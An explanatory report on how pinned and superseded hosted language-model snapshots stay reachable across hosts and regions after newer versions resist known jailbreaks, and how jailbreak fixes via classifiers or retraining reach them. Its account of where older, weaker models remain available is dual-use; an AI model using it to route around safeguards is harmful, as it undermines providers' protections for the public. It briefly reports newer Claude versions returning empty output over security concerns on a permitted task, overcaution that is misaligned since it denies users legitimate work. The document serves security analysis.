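# Pinned and superseded AI model versions as windows of exposure to known jailbreaks

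## What are model versions, pinning and windows of exposure?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, and sell access to them over the internet. For most customers, the model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends it requests. Customers pay by the amount of text sent and received. A model offered this way is a hosted model, and any company that runs one and sells access to it is a host, whether or not it developed the model.

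Most of what the host runs is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. After that, the weights stay fixed. They determine how likely each possible next piece of text is for a given input, and the host's software draws the reply from those likelihoods, so the same weights can give two different answers to the same question. To change the model itself, the developer has to train it further, which produces a new set of weights.

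Customers' programs reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for requests between computers. OpenAI's *API Overview* explains that the customer creates a secret key, which the program attaches to every request. Each request also contains the text for the model and the model's name. The name is a string of characters in the customer's code, so the customer can switch models by editing it.

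### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

OpenAI first offered GPT-4o in 2024, and its *GPT-4o* page lists three dated releases: gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Each is a snapshot, a fixed release that a customer can request by its exact name. Plain gpt-4o is an alias, a general name that OpenAI can point to whichever snapshot it chooses. An alias does not necessarily lead to the newest version. On that page, gpt-4o appeared beside the August snapshot although the November one was already listed. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* recalled that gpt-4o had originally led to the May snapshot and that OpenAI moved it forward some weeks after a newer one came out.

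Pinning means configuring software to call one exact model snapshot instead of following updates. A program that requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gets the August weights for as long as OpenAI serves them, while one that requests gpt-4o gets whichever snapshot OpenAI has assigned to that name that day.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a pinned snapshot. Anthropic used to put dates in its model names, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias. It dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned snapshot, though it is commonly mistaken for an alias. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat without a break since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions, according to *Silent Updates* (2026).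 All nine providers in that study offered versioned names of some kind, five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Someone who tests a jailbreak against an alias at one of the other seven may therefore have trouble establishing which model answered.

### Why developers pin

Software built on a language model comes to depend on undocumented behaviors of a particular version, such as replying with only data and no commentary, or writing dates in a certain way. A new version may not share these behaviors.

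*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved considerably. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June than in March. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, so customers who stayed on the March version kept the more permissive one. This last result is the most relevant to jailbreaks because it shows that two releases under one product name can differ in what they refuse. It is only indirect evidence, however, because a model that declines a plainly worded question may still answer a disguised one.

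An application can break because a newer model version is more cautious. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test that gave several versions of Anthropic's Claude the same programming prompts. One prompt asked for a record in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with some of the data missing. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the record, but the later Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one because of security concerns. In other cases, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. Most of these differences would not bother a person, but a program that expects a fixed format may stop working.

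So few trials make it hard to say how much of this is chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) runs every test item 50 times on each version, because a single change from a right answer to a wrong one may be random variation. Its results also depend on how strict the scoring is. On an instruction-following benchmark, the most recent migration it studied lowered the score by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring. A developer whose software needs exact compliance could therefore face a real regression that barely shows up under loose scoring, and detecting it takes many repeated runs.

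Pinning postpones that work, and providers recommend it. OpenAI calls pinned versions, together with the customer's own tests, the best way to get consistent behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 documentation likewise advised using specific versions in production and aliases for experimenting. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in software that uses language models, goes further and lists the absence of a pinned version as a defect, because weights, prompts and safety filters can change behind an alias without notice. This is sound advice for reliability, but a customer who pins a version also keeps whatever weaknesses its weights have.

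### Jailbreaks, and the two places where protection sits

Developers configure their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. It may place the request in a story, assign the model a role, spread the request over several harmless-looking messages, or write it in an unusual encoding.

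Part of a model's protection against jailbreaks is in its weights. Broadly, the developer trains the model on many examples of forbidden requests until it is likely to refuse them. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so it can fail on phrasings unlike those in the examples. The developer can train it again with successful jailbreaks included, but this produces new weights, so customers get this kind of fix only through a new snapshot.

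The rest of the protection sits around the model, so the host can fix it without a new snapshot. A classifier, a separate program that labels text as acceptable or not, can inspect what a user sends or what the model returns and block it. The host can also check who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has "misalignment monitoring" that checks for potential issues while the model works as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. This monitoring is aimed at the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks as such. The changelog also lists GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research that is open only to organisations OpenAI has approved.

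Pinning fixes the model but not necessarily the defences around it. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model name, and releases any updated version under a new name. It makes no such promise about the surrounding infrastructure, which it says includes safety classifiers, and it tells customers that an infrastructure change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave oddly. *Test Before You Deploy* may have recorded such a change when code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, though a single failure could also be random variation. In principle, a host can therefore strengthen the defences around an old snapshot without any action by the customer, though it may not do so. The defences may also differ between platforms. Anthropic said in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical on every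 platform, but each platform's operator controls its own filters.

### The window of exposure in software security

In computer security, a window of exposure is the period in which a known weakness remains usable. Bruce Schneier (2000) wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that a vulnerability in a product opens a "window of exposure", which lasts "until the vulnerability is patched, and that patch is installed". Installation matters here because a patch, the vendor's correction to the program, protects nobody until it is installed.

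Schneier divided the window of exposure into five phases. In the first, the flaw exists but no one knows of it. In the second, someone discovers it and a few people know. In the third, someone announces it and many people know. In the fourth, someone publishes a tool that automates the attack, and the number of people able to carry it out grows very quickly. In the fifth, the vendor issues a patch, and the danger declines as customers install it. He measured total exposure as the area under the curve of danger over time, so a short period of great danger can equal a long period of slight danger. In Crypto-Gram (2001) he noted that the danger never returns to zero, since some people never install the patch.

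Three months after Schneier's first essay, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, tested this picture on records of real break-ins. Their data came from the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of computer attacks. One of their three cases concerned phf, a small program that came with widely used web server software and that let an outsider run commands on the server:

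- On 5 February 1996 Jennifer Myers, who had discovered the flaw, disclosed it on a public mailing list.
- Within weeks IBM and two emergency response centres published instructions for correcting it.
- In June 1996 the first known script to automate the attack appeared.
- In August 1996 reported intrusions rose sharply, six months after the correction.
- In November 1998 intrusions were still coming in.

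In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before the reported break-ins, and the study concluded that nearly all of the break-ins were preventable. It also found that automation, more than disclosure, set off the waves of attacks. The records cover only victims who chose to report, so they are a poor guide to the total number of attacks, but this does not affect the order of events. The study did not attribute the delay to carelessness alone. Cautious organisations test a patch before installing it, "rightfully so", to make sure that it causes no new problems, and they have much the same motive for pinning a model.

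### The same timeline for a hosted model

The steps carry over to hosted models fairly well until the fix has to reach the customer.

| Step | Software on the customer's own machine | Hosted model called by name |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a flaw in the program | Someone finds an input that gets past the refusals |
| Disclosure | The finder tells the vendor or the public | The finder tells the developer or the public |
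| Fix released | The vendor issues a patch | The developer strengthens the filters, or trains and releases a new snapshot |
| Fix reaches the customer | The customer installs the patch | A filter change takes effect wherever the host applies it; a new snapshot takes effect when the customer changes the name or an alias moves |
| Latest possible end | None: an unpatched copy can run indefinitely | The old snapshot stops answering on the last host that offers it |

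In the phf case, automation came four months after disclosure, but for jailbreaks it may be immediate. Arbaugh and his co-authors counted detailed written instructions as a form of scripting, so a jailbreak that works by wording alone would count as automated as soon as someone posts the wording.

Suppose a jailbreak works on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and OpenAI has trained a later model to resist it. The August snapshot is then superseded, meaning that its developer offers a newer replacement but the old model still answers requests. A model is deprecated when its developer announces a date for withdrawing it, and retired on that date, after which requests fail. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that this snapshot will shut down on 14 January 2027, 29 months after the date in its name, and recommended gpt-6-luna as the replacement. If no filter catches the jailbreak, a customer who pinned the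 snapshot and never changed the setting is exposed to it until the shutdown.

Other customers stop using an old version sooner, some without noticing. For most deployments on its cloud service, Microsoft lets customers choose one of three settings: move to each new default version as it arrives, move only when the current version expires, or never move automatically. The first closes the window of exposure to any weakness that the new default no longer has. The other two keep the old version in use until it is retired, at which point the application breaks under the third setting. Some developers change the model's name in their code only after the application breaks, which *When the Model Retires* (2026) calls reactive migration.

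A company that hosts a model can end the window of exposure for all its customers in a day by retiring the model. With ordinary software, as Schneier complained, no central authority controls the size and shape of the window, because each administrator decides whether to patch. But a host can only retire a model on its own service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its models, both run by partner companies, follow their own retirement schedules, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

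Adopting a new snapshot is also a bigger change than installing a software patch. A patch usually alters a small part of a program, but a new snapshot replaces all the weights, which can change useful behavior along with the weak refusals.

Old model versions are also often easier for attackers to reach than unpatched computers were in the 1990s. Intruders then had to find a machine whose owner had not installed the patch, and some scanned networks of several million computers to do so. With a hosted model, someone who holds a key can often just write the old version's name into the request. Exposure therefore takes two forms. In exposure through a pinned application, a business has built its product on an old snapshot, and the product can be attacked by its users or through the documents it reads. In exposure through direct access, a person deliberately obtains the old snapshot because it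 is easier to misuse. A business can end the first by migrating, but the second lasts as long as any host still sells the old version to that person. Assessing a jailbreak that no longer works on the newest model therefore means finding out where it still works, for whom and for how long.

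## How long do superseded models stay reachable, and through which hosts?

A superseded snapshot usually stays on sale long after its replacement appears. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has scheduled the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to shut down on 14 January 2027, 17 months later. The notice period covers only the last three of those months. The minimum notice that a host promises is therefore a poor guide to the window of exposure, which depends much more on how long the host waits before deprecating a model and whether another host keeps it longer.

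### Lifecycle stages and minimum notice

The large hosts all sort their models into stages, but they do not always use the same word to mean the same thing. OpenAI's stages are active, deprecated and shutdown, its word for retired. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models (those offered for ordinary commercial use) and three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as those built for coding. Models with "preview" in their name may get as little as two weeks.

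Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires any publicly released model. It has a legacy stage between active and deprecated, for models that no longer get updates and may be deprecated later. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release. In October 2025 it listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose name includes the date 29 September 2025, as available until at least 29 September 2026. It deprecated the model the day after that date and set its retirement for 30 November.

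Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other developers through its cloud service Azure, sets a generally available model's retirement date on the day of launch, normally 18 months ahead. It makes no separate announcement later, but it emails customers who still use the model at least 60 days before retirement. Preview models initially get about 90 days, which Microsoft sometimes extends. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the usual 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12.

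Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through Bedrock, where "legacy" means what other hosts call deprecated: the model still works, but AWS has set its end date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026 stay available for at least 12 months and spend at least the last six in the legacy state. For models with end dates after 1 February 2026, AWS calls the later part of the legacy period "public extended access", during which the model's developer may charge more.

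AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers everything launched since then and drops the general 12-month minimum. Each model now has its own terms, with a legacy period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception because Bedrock follows OpenAI's retirement terms for it. If other developers got the same arrangement, most of the differences between hosts described below would disappear for new models.

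Google sells its Gemini models through the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates for models on the Gemini API, and Google promises advance notice of the exact date without saying how much. For previews, a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* gives a minimum notice of two weeks. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

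| Host | Minimum notice before retirement | Can new customers start using a deprecated model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 months for image models and specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Yes, under the current definition |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days | The current definition contains no bar; the one of October 2025 did |
| Gemini API | No general figure for stable models | Varies; Google limited Gemini 2.5 to past users before deprecating it |
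| Google Cloud | No figure in days | Not in the last month before retirement |
| Microsoft Azure | Date fixed at launch, normally 18 months ahead; email at least 60 days before | No; access closes to them 12 months after launch |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | No; existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without use |

### What hosts do in practice

Hosts do not always meet their own minimums. OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, half of what it promises for generally available models. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons but has not said that either applied here. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later, on 9 March. In several Bedrock regions, AWS listed Claude 3 Sonnet as entering the legacy state on 10 October 2026 and ending 34 days later,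 on 13 November, although its stated minimum is six months.

Anthropic has kept its promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but the margin has shrunk. In 2025, it gave users 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3. Each of its five deprecation announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days.

Providers also postpone retirement dates. In September 2025 OpenAI scheduled its early GPT-4 Turbo snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview to end on 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The following April, a new list gave the date as 23 October. The snapshot would by then have been nearly three years old, so a preview label and a short notice period do not guarantee that a model will be retired quickly. Google's list of June 2026 gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September Google told users that it had not deprecated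 the 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. It deprecated the Pro and Flash versions on 2 November and stopped serving them under those names on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

Google also ended them in an unusual way. On most services, a request for a retired model fails, but Google has started sending such requests to a newer model. A program that asks for gemini-2.5-pro now gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google ended Gemini 3.7 Flash the same way on 8 October 2026, 56 days after making it generally available, with no earlier warning in its release notes. Rerouting ends exposure to the old model's jailbreaks on that service as fully as a shutdown would, because neither customers who forget to update nor attackers can still call the old weights there. It also takes away the stability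 that customers pinned a version to get.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be retiring old snapshots sooner than they used to. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was due to stay on OpenAI's API until 23 October 2026, about 40 months after its date. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16. At Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku lasted 25 months, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each got 12 to 14.

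This comparison is biased because it includes only retired models, and recent models that will last a long time have not been retired yet. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active in mid-November 2026, a month after the earliest retirement date Anthropic had given. But Microsoft's move from 18 months to 12 for newer OpenAI models also suggests that lifetimes are getting shorter, and it avoids this bias because Microsoft sets those dates at launch.

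None of these hosts links a model's ordinary retirement date to how easily people can jailbreak it. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave the same reason for restricting Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model early over safety or security, but otherwise how long a model stays available depends on the cost of running it and the time customers need to move.

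### Who may still use a deprecated model

A business that has already pinned a model keeps its access when the host closes the model to new customers. But the closure affects direct access, which requires an account that the host will still serve, and hosts differ considerably on who can have one.

OpenAI currently defines a deprecated model as one that customers can use until its shutdown date. It was stricter with gpt-4-32k, a GPT-4 variant that could take in longer texts. OpenAI announced the end of that model on 6 June 2024, limited it to existing users from 17 June, and shut it down a year later. It has announced no such limit for GPT-4o, so someone who opens a new account in December 2026 can apparently still request the August 2024 snapshot by name.

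Anthropic's documentation no longer bars new customers from using deprecated models. The version of 28 October 2025 defined a deprecated model as one "no longer available for new customers", which existing users could keep using until retirement. By 17 November 2026, the definition was a model that still functions but that Anthropic no longer recommends and has named a replacement for. Anthropic does not explain the edit, so it is unclear whether it changed its practice or only its wording, or how strictly it applied the old rule. Nothing in the current terms stops a new customer from starting to use a deprecated Claude model during its last 60 days.

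Microsoft's rule is the most detailed. From twelve months after a model version launches, only Azure subscriptions that have already deployed that exact version can use it. A new subscription doesn't qualify, even if the same organisation opens it. Subscriptions that qualify can keep their existing deployments and create new ones until the version's retirement date. GPT-5 closed to new subscriptions in August 2026, but those that had already deployed it can use it until 6 February 2027.

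Bedrock shuts out new customers at the start of the legacy period, and AWS may, at its discretion, cut off existing customers after 15 days of inactivity. The inactivity rule can reduce the number of dormant accounts with access to an old model, and it would block someone using stolen credentials for an account that had stopped using the model, but it doesn't affect customers who send requests regularly. Google Cloud blocks new access only in the final month. The Gemini API had no comparable general rule, but in September 2026, six weeks before deprecating any of the 2.5 models, Google limited them to people who had already actively used them.

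All these rules apply only to the host's own customers, not to the people who use those customers' products. If a company has built a chatbot on a model that closed to new customers last year, anyone who can open the chatbot can still send text to that model, through whatever checks the company has added.

### The same model on different hosts

Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API, Microsoft Foundry on Azure, and the Claude services that Anthropic manages on AWS and Google Cloud. They don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages. The same Claude model can therefore have two retirement dates on AWS, one for Bedrock and one for the service Anthropic manages.

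The table below compares the date on the developer's own API with the date on another host. The Bedrock dates from 13 November 2026 onwards were still only planned when AWS listed them, and the Azure dates come from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, so some may have changed since.

| Model | Ends on the developer's API | Ends on another host | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026, Bedrock in Canada | 494 days later |
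| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026, Bedrock in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore | 381 days later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 13 November 2026, Bedrock in Mumbai and London | 267 days later |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 in 11 Bedrock regions; 27 November 2026 in Canada | 143 and 221 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026, Bedrock in 23 regions | 121 days later |
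| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027, Bedrock in three US regions | 156 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027, Bedrock in 31 regions | 129 days later |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027, Azure | 57 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026, Azure | 92 days earlier |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026, Azure | 105 days earlier |

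The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 is accurate only to within about a week, because Anthropic's lists give different retirement dates. The list from late October 2025 gave 22 October in one place and 29 October in another, and the current list gives 28 October.

For most recent Claude models, the gap between Anthropic's retirement date and Bedrock's is four or five months. This is roughly what the rules would produce, since Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, Bedrock gives at least six months, and the two announcements come close together. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were eight days apart. AWS lets the model's developer set the price during extended access, so the developer also has a role in the wait on Bedrock.

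The gaps of a year or more all come from particular regions, which are groups of data centres in one area. Customers choose which region handles a request. AWS warns that a model can stay active in some regions after it has left others, and Claude 3 Sonnet is the extreme case. Its replacement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a June 2024 date in its name, so by November 2026 Claude 3 Sonnet had been superseded for 29 months.

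In the last Bedrock regions to begin winding down Claude 3 Sonnet, AWS dates the start of the legacy state to 10 October 2026 (Mumbai, Singapore and London) and 15 October (Canada). If those dates mean what AWS's definitions imply, the model was active there until then and open to new customers nearly 15 months after Anthropic had switched it off.

AWS does not explain why some regions lag so far behind, but newer models tend to arrive late or not at all in some places, and certain customers cannot move their data. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's forum, describes a privacy-sensitive family wellness application that has to keep its processing in Canada. The recommended replacements for Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be available only through global, US or EU locations. Microsoft also cautions that successive versions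 of a model may not be available in the same regions. These customers have a good reason to stay on the old model, and as long as the host keeps it running for them, it is running for others in the region too.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by contrast, stay available longer from their developer, OpenAI, than from Microsoft. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from its regional Standard deployments on 31 March 2026, moving them automatically to GPT-5.1, and its June schedule gave 1 October as the retirement date for the version as a whole. A business that follows Microsoft's automatic upgrades could therefore have left the snapshot more than nine months before OpenAI stops serving it. The upgrade helps protect that business's own application, but anyone who wants the old snapshot can still get it from OpenAI.

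Published lists also contradict one another. Anthropic says that its retirement dates apply to Microsoft Foundry, and by those dates Claude Opus 4.1 ended on 5 August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends on 30 November. Microsoft's June schedule gave 19 October for both. Anthropic's list is more recent, so it is probably the better guide. By Anthropic's dates, Microsoft's schedule was more than two months late for Opus 4.1 and six weeks early for Sonnet 4.5.

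Google's two services also differ. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's forum, reported no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API but 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud. The difference is reversed for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini API has sent requests for it to a newer model since 8 October 2026, but on 16 November Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash, among the models customers could use for delayed, discounted processing. So the rerouting closed the window of exposure on the Gemini API but apparently not on Google Cloud.

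### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning trains a developer's model further on a customer's own examples, usually to make it better at one narrow job. It produces a variant that only that customer's software can call. The variant starts from the old snapshot's weights, so it may carry over their weaknesses, and a host has to decide separately when to retire it.

OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base model, so fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 GPT-4o will stop on 14 January 2027 along with the original. Earlier, when it deprecated the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shut down in September 2024, it exempted the models that customers had fine-tuned from it. It later listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. If that entry covers the June 2023 copies, their shutdown date is 25 months after their base model's.

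Fine-tuned copies last much longer on Azure, where Microsoft ends training and use on separate dates. Existing customers can create new fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and run them until 1 October 2027. The October date is a year after the one Microsoft gave for the ordinary snapshot and 260 days after OpenAI's own shutdown. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the last day is 14 October 2027. People who have never used these models on Azure cannot gain access this way, so the longer window mainly affects businesses that already depend on them and the people who use those businesses' products.

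Once a model enters the legacy state on Bedrock, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on it, but those who fine-tuned it earlier can keep their existing deployments and set up new ones.

### Access after the retirement date

Customers can sometimes keep using a model after it is retired from the public service. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for one customer, after a shutdown date, but customers have to ask its sales team. AWS states that requests to a model fail after its end date "unless there is a private arrangement between you and the provider". Neither company publishes how many such arrangements exist, for which models, or on what conditions, so outsiders cannot measure their effect on the window of exposure. The arrangements are negotiated and presumably expensive, so they are an unlikely route for someone who just wants a weaker model, but a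 business that pays for one keeps its own pinned application exposed to known jailbreaks for as long as the contract runs.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company said it would keep the model available to all paying users of claude.ai, its chat service, and would open it on the API to people who applied, with the intention of granting requests liberally. Opus 3 came out in early 2024, and Anthropic says users and researchers were especially attached to it. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

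Opus 3 is listed as retired, and ordinary customers' requests for it through the public API fail. But a monthly subscription is still enough to reach it, so a model's status in a deprecation list does not establish whether it is reachable, even on the developer's own services.

### Open-weight models

Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models cannot be retired the way hosted ones can. The developer can release and recommend a better-protected version, but it cannot recall the earlier files, and anyone with a copy can keep running it on their own or rented computers.

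Hosts withdraw open-weight models from sale at different times. Microsoft scheduled Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to leave Azure on 13 June 2026, while Bedrock was to keep it until 30 March 2027, 290 days longer. DeepSeek-R1 was to leave Azure on 13 August 2026 and Bedrock on 30 March 2027. Azure listed DeepSeek-V3.1 twice, once sold directly by Microsoft and once through a partner called Fireworks, with retirement dates 12 days apart. Microsoft listed no retirement date for several other open-weight models, including its own Phi-4.

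The effect of a host withdrawing a model depends on the model's size. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and runs on a good personal computer, so losing a cloud host is a minor inconvenience to a determined user. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and needs a server with several specialised processors. Azure was to drop it in June 2026 and Bedrock in July, and each such withdrawal leaves fewer places where people without that equipment can use it cheaply. Access becomes more expensive but doesn't end, because anyone willing to rent the hardware can still run the model. Neither Meta nor any host can choose when the last copy stops running.

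## When a jailbreak is fixed, which model versions get the fix?

An old jailbreak may stop working before the old snapshot is retired, because the host can update the filters around the model. A retirement schedule doesn't show whether the host does this.

### From report to fix

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against misuse for biological weapons, it also described how it looks for jailbreaks. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks, works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for them, and runs monitoring programs over stored conversations. These programs are too slow to block a reply as the model writes it, but they are more accurate than the filters that do.

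The company then ranks the jailbreak by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending partly on the threat. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for ranking jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as merely informational.

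Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious that month if no other tool could find it. It would rank at zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak that works only on a superseded model will usually rank lower as better tools spread, so the developer has less reason to fix it quickly. The exception is when newer tools could give the same help but refuse to, because the old model may then still be an attacker's easiest source.

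Next, the developer decides whether to make the fix in the weights, in a classifier or in both. In Anthropic's quick method, a language model writes many variations on the reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains the classifier to block inputs like them. The company found that this greatly reduced the success of similar jailbreaks but helped less against dissimilar ones.

### Fixes in the weights

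A fix made by training reaches only new snapshots because hosts do not change the weights of a stable version. On Azure, Microsoft freezes a model's weights and API when the model becomes generally available. It still patches the software that runs the model, but it says its patches for security vulnerabilities "don't affect outputs". Those patches can't fix a jailbreak, because fixing one means changing the output.

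Microsoft reserves the right to change the weights of preview models. When it withdraws a preview, it either ends the service or moves customers to a newer version, usually with at least 30 days' notice, and customers cannot stay on the old one. A customer using a preview, which Microsoft advises against for production software, may therefore get a better-protected model sooner than a customer on a stable release. Azure's government clouds also replace versions quickly. They typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between the old and new versions. By contrast, Microsoft does not automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, in which customers reserve computing capacity, so these customers stay on the old weights until they migrate themselves or the version is retired.

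It is unclear what Anthropic means when it says that a legacy model "will no longer receive updates". The word "updates" may refer only to product features, but if it refers to the classifiers, a legacy model would get no protection against newly discovered jailbreaks. It can't refer to the weights of a pinned snapshot, because those never change. The question had no practical effect in mid-November 2026, because Anthropic's status table listed no model as legacy.

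### What happened when OpenAI moved an alias

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded how an alias change affected known jailbreaks. Every two weeks they ran a set of attacks against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories such as malicious software and physical harm. They also used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer gave the requested help, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 95% of the time on a sample of 640 answers.

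On 16 February 2024 the alias for GPT-3.5 moved from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, and all but one of the attacks began to lose effectiveness. Prompts written by hand and shared online largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise the question, for example by encoding it. Attacks in which a program keeps rewriting the prompt until the model complies held up much better.

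The GPT-4 alias provides a rough control because it stayed on its June 2023 snapshot throughout, and only two attacks on it weakened, both slightly. If OpenAI had put a new filter in front of all its models in February, the attacks on GPT-4 should have weakened too. The improvement in GPT-3.5 therefore probably came from the new weights, in which case customers who had pinned the June snapshot didn't get it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have added a filter for GPT-3.5 alone, and the study tracked the alias rather than the old snapshot.

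Attack success rates also changed slightly while the version behind each name stayed the same. Chu and his co-authors suspected that OpenAI had made small unannounced updates. A change to a filter would produce this pattern, but so would random variation in the replies or a change in GPT-4's behavior as a judge. These small shifts in success rates are weak evidence that OpenAI was quietly strengthening old snapshots in 2024, and even weaker evidence about its practice now.

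### How well a filter can protect a model that does not change

A filter that reads only the customer's input can work in front of any model version. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, 2025) tested whether such a filter can keep up with new jailbreaks. They assumed that the model behind the filter was fixed, as it is for a customer who has pinned a snapshot. They reasoned that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its own defences are often months behind the latest attacks.

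The team assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests came from real conversations with chatbots, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated using JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. The draws included only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with many different harmful questions. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites.

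The team trained a small language model as a detector on the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week, treating its own verdicts on the previous week's inputs as correct. With the detector set to block one in a thousand ordinary requests, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on labels written by people did no better.

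This worked because popular jailbreaks changed little from week to week in 2023. When the team tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. The team also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it, and left out jailbreaks spread over several messages. Anthropic or OpenAI could not expect a 0.3% miss rate against determined attackers in 2026.

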